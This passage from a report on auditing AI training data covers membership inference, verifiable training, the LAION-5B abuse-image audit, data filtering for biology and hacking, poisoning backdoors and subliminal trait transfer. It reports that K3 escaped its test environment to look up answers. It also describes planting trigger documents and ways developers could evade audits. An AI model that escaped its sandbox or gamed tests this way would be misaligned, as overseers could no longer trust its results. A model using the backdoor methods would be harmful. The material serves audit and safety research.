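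The stronger tests avoid this by comparing different models' losses on the same text. LiRA trains many extra models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group's losses are closer to the real model's. If models trained without the recipe also have a loss of about 2.6 on it, the real model's low loss is not evidence that it was trained on the recipe.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied LiRA to models with up to a billion parameters. LiRA worked better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other text, so guessing gives 0.5. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.7 that wrongly flags 1% of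 the other texts catches about 6% of the training texts, as in the recipe example. An outsider would do worse with a commercial model, because they could not train dozens of comparable models.

Puerto and colleagues argue that membership inference works if the tester combines many documents, as researchers also found for audio models. Under the same assumptions, averaging the scores of 25 independent articles would raise the detection rate from 6% to about 92%, still with 1% false alarms. But averaging also magnifies any other difference between the tested articles and the comparison articles. If a newspaper's style is a little easier to predict than the comparison articles' style, a large enough sample will make the newspaper look like training data even if the developer never used it. To avoid this, the newspaper would need comparison articles in its own style that the model cannot have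 seen, such as unpublished drafts.

Many commercial services also don't reveal the loss. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this using a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove the result of a calculation without revealing the private data behind it. The developer commits to a fixed set of weights before the auditor chooses a text, then proves what loss the model has on that text. Producing the proof took 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters. An auditor could then trust the reported loss without seeing the weights, but would still be uncertain whether a low loss means that the model trained on the text.

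### Proof-of-training-data

Someone who withdraws work from a dataset wants evidence that the developer left it out of training, but membership inference is too weak to provide this for a single text. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed a public data trust that would ask developers for records of their training runs. The proposal relied on proof-of-learning, a 2021 method in which the developer saves checkpoints and a verifier reruns the training between some of them.

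Choi and colleagues turned this into a test of claims about data, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the verifier the dataset, the code and the checkpoints. Their main addition is a rule that ties the training run to the dataset. The developer computes a digest of every item, combines the digests with a random number it chooses, and computes a final digest from the result. This final digest is the seed that determines the model's initial weights and the order of the data. If the developer later removes a book from the dataset it shows the verifier, the seed changes, and the new order no longer matches the checkpoints.

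The verifier uses the score M(d) again to see whether the checkpoints match. Choi and colleagues found that a model's memorization of a text is strongest at the checkpoint right after it trained on the text, then gradually fades. If the reported data and order are true, the scores therefore peak at the expected checkpoints. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the data, which adds about 1.3% to the compute used for the original training, and can rerun any section of the training that looks suspicious.

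They tried out several ways of cheating on GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters:

| What a dishonest developer does | What the verifier can notice |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one training run to the end of another | The weights jump, and the model has no memory of the earlier data |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | The scores don't peak where they should |
| Claims to have used more data than it did | Too many of the claimed texts have low scores |
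| Adds undisclosed data to one section | The weights move too far, and a rerun gives a different result |

Undisclosed data is the hardest to detect, because the verifier cannot compute a score for text it does not know about. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to one of 18 sections of the training run. The scores looked normal, and only the changes in the weights gave the verifier a reason to rerun that section. The added code was about 25 million tokens, the equivalent of 190 books of 130,000 tokens each. One novelist's books would be a far smaller addition, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

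### What researchers have built since

The tests of 2023 had to allow for rounding differences, and a dishonest developer can hide small changes within that allowance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed these differences between three types of processor. The trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds the results and records which way it rounded close cases so that the auditor can do the same. The auditor repeats the whole training run, and if the results differ, the two sides can search for the first step where they disagreed. The method worked on an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

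In 2026 OPEN-1B extended exact repetition to the full pre-training of a much larger model. But *OVIG* (2026) points out that this remains hard with the optimised systems developers normally use for training.

An auditor can save money by rerunning only a sample of steps. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the probability of catching a developer who has cheated in k of N steps when the auditor checks s of them at random:

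P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps out of N. With 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, the auditor has a 5% chance of catching a single false step, a 23% chance of catching at least one of five, and a 41% chance of catching at least one of ten. A developer who trains on one withdrawn article in one step is therefore unlikely to be caught.

Xia and colleagues try to improve these odds by concentrating the checks on steps with unusual changes in the loss or the weights. When they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters, the unusual steps included 9 of the 15 with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 that the trainer had skipped. On a smaller model, the method shortened audits by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but lengthened the audit by 38% in a test with skipped steps that did not look unusual.

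All of these methods require the auditor to see the data, so a developer that wants to keep its data secret needs another method. A zero-knowledge proof of the training itself would be ideal, but Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an older image classifier. At that rate, a proof covering as many steps as OPEN-1B's training would take more than two years, and each training step for a large language model requires much more computation.

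Secure hardware is faster. *PAL\*M* (2026) uses it to certify properties of the datasets and training runs for large generative models. The auditor has to trust the hardware, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantees fail completely if an attacker extracts the secret key from even one processor.

A simple log requires even fewer resources but provides weaker evidence. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a log that lists the documents in every batch and reveals any later tampering. According to the paper, checking the log does not confirm that the training took place as recorded. A developer could write false entries from the start.

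### What a developer could still leave out

Even a perfect rerun covers only the part of training that the auditor repeats. OPEN-1B's audit covers pre-training, but most commercial models go through several later stages. Choi and colleagues' method does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the developer would have to commit to the data before it exists. An audit of fine-tuning can confirm what the trainer added to an existing model, but it reveals nothing about the data originally used to train that model.

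A developer could also disguise the source of its data by having another model rewrite a collection of pirated novels and then training only on the rewritten text. If it published that text, every step of the training would match the dataset, but the novelists would not find their names or sentences in it. To discover the pirated source, an auditor would need records of how the developer made the synthetic data, or information from an employee.

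These limits matter less for claims about large amounts of data. If a developer claims to have trained only on licensed text but took half of its data from Common Crawl, random reruns would almost certainly expose the false claim. Existing methods therefore protect a big publisher or a whole archive better than they protect a single contributor.

### The LAION-5B audit

Open data can also reveal problems that testing a model would not. In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, began examining LAION-5B, the public collection of captioned image links. Another researcher had suspected that it contained child sexual abuse material after seeing keywords in the data, according to Fortune (2023).

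LAION had filtered the dataset before release. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reported that Thiel's team compared hashes of images with lists of known illegal ones, a method that covered only a subset of the dataset. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported that the study found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

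The discovery changed how experts explained what image generators could do. A second article in Fortune (2023) reported that researchers had thought some generators could produce abusive images only by combining what they learned from adult pornography and harmless photos of children. People who could examine only the models could not rule out that explanation. The audit showed that developers had trained on a dataset that linked to real abuse images, though it did not show how much those images contributed to any model's abilities. Each developer downloaded the images separately, so some may have found dead links or filtered out part of the material.

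LAION (2024) cleaned the withdrawn dataset to produce Re-LAION-5B, using 16.2 million digests of known illegal images and links from two child protection organisations. LAION already had digests of the images in its dataset, which researchers had computed in 2023 to guard against someone replacing the pictures behind the links, so it could find matches without anyone opening a link or looking at an image.

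LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the audit, and estimates that most of the others were dead. It calls 2,236 an upper bound and rejects claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links. That bound covers only material the organisations already knew about, because matching can only find images that are already on a list. To reduce the remaining risk, LAION also removed about 65 million entries that had suspicious captions and that its software rated as very likely unsafe.

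That broader removal also helps people clean old copies. They can compare their copy with the new version and delete every entry that is not in the new one. They cannot use the comparison to identify the illegal links, because only about one in 29,000 of the deleted entries is suspected of being illegal. But this cleaning is voluntary, and LAION was still urging laboratories to stop using the old version eight months after withdrawing it.

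Models are harder to clean up. The Stanford report recommended that distributors stop offering, where feasible, image generators trained on LAION-5B. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the company Runway removed one of the best known, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face only around the time of the dataset's re-release. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

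Because the list was public, anyone could use it to look for the illegal images. Thiel argued that a scrape of the whole internet should have stayed within a research project and not been released openly without much more care. LAION replies that open datasets let the whole community find and fix such problems. It now asks people who want Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research, so auditors can still get the data and LAION has a record of who has it.

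A company that scraped a private dataset from the web may well have collected some of the same images. If it found them, it could delete them without telling anyone, and outsiders would not learn which models it had trained on them.

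## Filtered training data as evidence for safety claims

The LAION-5B audit found a danger in the training data that tests of the models had not revealed. Conversely, some AI developers remove hazardous material from the training data and cite the removal as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If that evidence is sound, outsiders can use provenance records to learn something about how a model behaves as well as where its data came from.

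The safety argument for filtering training data matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Filtering out dangerous knowledge before training might protect people for longer than teaching the model to refuse.

### Filtering hazardous biology before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web dataset DCLM.

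The full filter has two stages. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents about hazardous biology, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. A small classifier then checked the flagged documents and rejected those it classified as being about hazardous biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

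To be cautious, the researchers removed every web document that the keywords flagged, which was 8.42% of the total. In the last phase of training, which uses more carefully selected text, the keywords flagged 9.36% of the documents. The researchers removed all of these for one model, but for another they removed only the ones the classifier also rejected, which were 4.96% of the documents. The classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents, which suggests that filtering by keywords alone removed a lot of harmless text.

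O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. The questions test facts, so a high score does not mean a model could help someone build a weapon. Many are also easy to guess, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model cannot compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably suffer.

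O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the ignorance would last by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, is additional training that scrambles how a model processes harmful topics. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, but this had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance. Unlearning methods try to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, and the researchers had in effect trained such a model from the start.

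Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is still a small obstacle in absolute terms, since it took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on, because the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. Nobody has measured how much good text an attacker would need.

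Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards held up against someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract in the prompt.

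O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about a model of this size, but it is less convincing for a more capable model, which could explain a difficult paper to a beginner or combine several papers. Many chatbots can also search the web, so a record of what the developer removed is evidence about what the model can answer on its own, but not about what it can do with a search tool.

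### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger model. It introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, in October 2026 and released the weights in November.

Moonshot had noticed that the model got better at hacking as its later training continued, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It traced the improvement to security-related text in a general data collection and to security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test asked each model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

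| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the model would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and anyone who wants a stronger one can download DeepSeek's.

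Filtering may have done less here than in the biology experiment because hacking depends on general programming skill. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find an error and test a fix has most of the skills needed to exploit the error. Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. Facts about a particular virus, by contrast, come from a small number of documents.

The timing may also explain the difference. K3.1 Pro is a further trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it began with whatever K3 had learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues' models did not start with knowledge from earlier training. Moonshot's scores cannot separate the two explanations. Outsiders cannot check the training data either, because K3's documentation does not disclose its pretraining datasets, according to NVIDIA's page about the model.

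Outsiders can test the released model, however. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model did about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. Neither model completed the hardest range, but no open-weight model had reached that level before. Someone who knew only that Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training data might have expected a much weaker model.

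Moonshot wanted to avoid an open release that pushed hacking ability beyond what was already available. It did not promise a model that cannot hack. Maier reports that Moonshot considered K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's result roughly fits this narrower claim, because it puts K3.1 Pro level with the best closed models of about four months earlier. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as people who check old software that rarely gets a security review.

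Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison with and without the removal. This would improve on merely saying that the data was filtered, which does not show whether the filter changed anything. But only Moonshot has the unfiltered version, so for now outsiders can check at most one of the two scores.

### A few planted documents

A filter removes only what it detects, and a very small amount of undetected material can affect a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data that trained the models to produce nonsense after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

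Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of documents the attacker controlled. Researchers had generally assumed that it depended on the share of the data, which would make large models harder to attack. A hundred documents were too few, but about 250 were enough for every size of model, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens.

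No summary of training data would reveal such a small addition. A developer could truthfully report that all its text came from a well-known web dataset, and the planted pages would be part of that dataset. Reading the documents would hardly help either. If the largest models' data consisted of 260 million documents averaging 1,000 tokens, an auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one planted document. Automated searches can cover every document, but the people running them need to know what to look for. Souly and colleagues cite another study in which a model learned a response to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data.

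These experiments do not show that any commercial model has a planted behaviour. Producing nonsense is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

Provenance records become much more useful after somebody discovers a planted document. If the trainer has recorded each document's source, it can find everything else from that source and check which of its models trained on that material. The maintainers of other datasets could do the same. With only a list of datasets, they would have to search for the text itself and might miss altered versions.

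### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In "Subliminal Learning" (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. They asked one model, the teacher, to act as if it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. After fine-tuning, the student was more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

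An auditor who inspected the student's training data would have found only numbers. Even a perfect content filter would have missed the trait, because no document mentioned it.

The effect is fragile, though. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight models. They found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights alone, and not when they trained all the weights. It was strongest when the addition was neither very small nor very large. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the student had the same opening instructions as in training, but it was only 12.9% without them. One model, Llama 3.1, did not pick up traits at all.

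Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to pass on a trait, and their evidence is good for the models they tested. The evidence is less clear for commercial services. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies there because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers.

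A record of training data should include which model generated each synthetic text and what instructions that model had, because a description of the content is not enough. The EU's form for training-data summaries does not cover the instructions. If an auditor knew that a dataset of numbers came from a model with a problem, they would at least know what to test for.

### Knowledge and behaviour

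Even a filter that removes all text on a subject may not change how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies that filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than those trained on unfiltered data. The researchers behind those studies suggested that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

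O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works better against precise knowledge than against tendencies, which would explain both results. Precise knowledge, such as how a particular virus mutates, comes from a small part of the training data, so a model cannot easily learn it if that part is missing. Tendencies, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, require no rare facts, and a model can develop them from almost any text. This hypothesis is based on a few fairly small models, but Moonshot's result also suggests that filtering works less well for broad skills than for particular facts.

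The distinction matters for claims about alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Web data includes many stories and discussions about AI systems that deceive people or resist control. A developer might remove them in the hope of making a model more honest. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, removing them could not guarantee honesty, because a model can give a dishonest answer without having read about a dishonest AI. It might even make the model worse at recognising such behaviour. Removal could still help, but the developer would have to train models with and without the text to know whether it did.

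The effect of training text is hard to predict even when researchers choose it carefully. O'Brien and colleagues tried to reinforce their filter by adding documents with false information about hazardous biology. They expected the models to become less knowledgeable, but the filtered models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. Nief and colleagues cite earlier research showing that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave much more widely. An auditor who read only a description of the data would probably not have predicted either result.

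### Which safety claims a record can support

Data records are most useful for supporting claims about the data. A developer that says it excluded a website can support this with a list of every training document and its source, if outsiders can confirm that the model was trained on those documents. OPEN-1B's developers made this possible for pretraining. Even if the list is confirmed, the data may contain copies of the website's text from other sources.

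A similar claim is that the training data did not contain the test questions. If a model has seen the questions, a high score on a safety or ability test may reflect memory. An auditor can search the training data for the wording of each question, but could miss translated or rewritten versions. Even with a clean training set, a model can still find the answers during the test. Constantin reports that in August, K3 escaped its closed test environment and looked up the answers online. An auditor needs logs of the test to detect this.

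Training data records and model tests together give stronger evidence about a model's knowledge than either does alone. If a model fails to answer questions about a subject, it may lack the knowledge, or the tester may not have asked in the right way. A record that the developer removed material on the subject from the training data makes the first explanation more likely. Fine-tuning gives further evidence, because it usually restores the model's answers quickly if the model still has the knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues caution that a stronger attack than theirs might still succeed.

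| Claim | What a complete record can show | What else an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer excluded a website | Whether any document came from it | Proof that the model trained on the recorded data, and a search for copies |
| Test questions were not in training | Whether their wording appears in the data | A search for rewritten questions, and logs of the test |
| The model does not know a hazardous subject | What the filter removed and what it missed | Knowledge tests before and after fine-tuning |
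| The model cannot help with a hazardous task | Very little | Tests with a search tool and with documents in the prompt |
| Nobody planted a hidden behaviour | Where each document came from | Searches for unusual behaviour, which cannot rule it out |
| The model is honest or follows its developer's aims | Almost nothing | Tests of behaviour, and monitoring after release |

Developers sometimes combine several of these claims in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. A filtered dataset can be a good part of such an argument if the developer uses it only to support claims about what the model knows. It would be misleading to treat the filter as evidence that the model is harmless in general.

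### Auditing hazardous data without spreading it

To check a filter, an auditor has to see the text it removed, which is the material the developer wanted to keep away from people. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, code and training data but withheld the removed text out of caution. This was sensible, because the filter had gathered documents on hazardous subjects into one collection.

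The protection is limited because DCLM is public and still contains the original pages. Withholding the selection makes those pages harder to find, but not secret. The risk is probably small here because the researchers deliberately chose fairly harmless material. A developer that had removed private or dangerous documents would have more reason to worry.

Publishing only the cleaned data can still reveal what was removed if the original collection is also public, because anyone can compare the two. A broad filter offers some protection, as LAION's did, because it also removes many harmless documents, which makes the dangerous ones harder to identify.

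Digests helped LAION find known illegal images, but they would not keep removed text hidden. If a developer published the digests of hazardous web pages, anyone with a copy of the archive could compute the digest of every page and use the matches to find the hazardous material.

A better solution is to give the removed text to a small number of auditors who are accountable for keeping it safe. They could read a sample of the removed documents to see how many were harmless, and a sample of the remaining ones to see what the filter missed. They could also test the unfiltered version of the model, which the developer should not release if the filter was necessary. Government institutes already do related work. In July, when Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, the British institute and its American counterpart jointly evaluated the model's hacking abilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). With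 access to both versions of K3.1 Pro, they could also have checked the effect of the filter.

The public would have to trust the auditors' judgement, much as NHS patients have to trust assurances about what happens inside the secure environment. But developers could publish far more than they do without revealing hazardous text. They could report how much they removed, on which subjects, how often the filter made mistakes and how test scores changed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result. The EU does not require developers to include such details in their training-data summaries.
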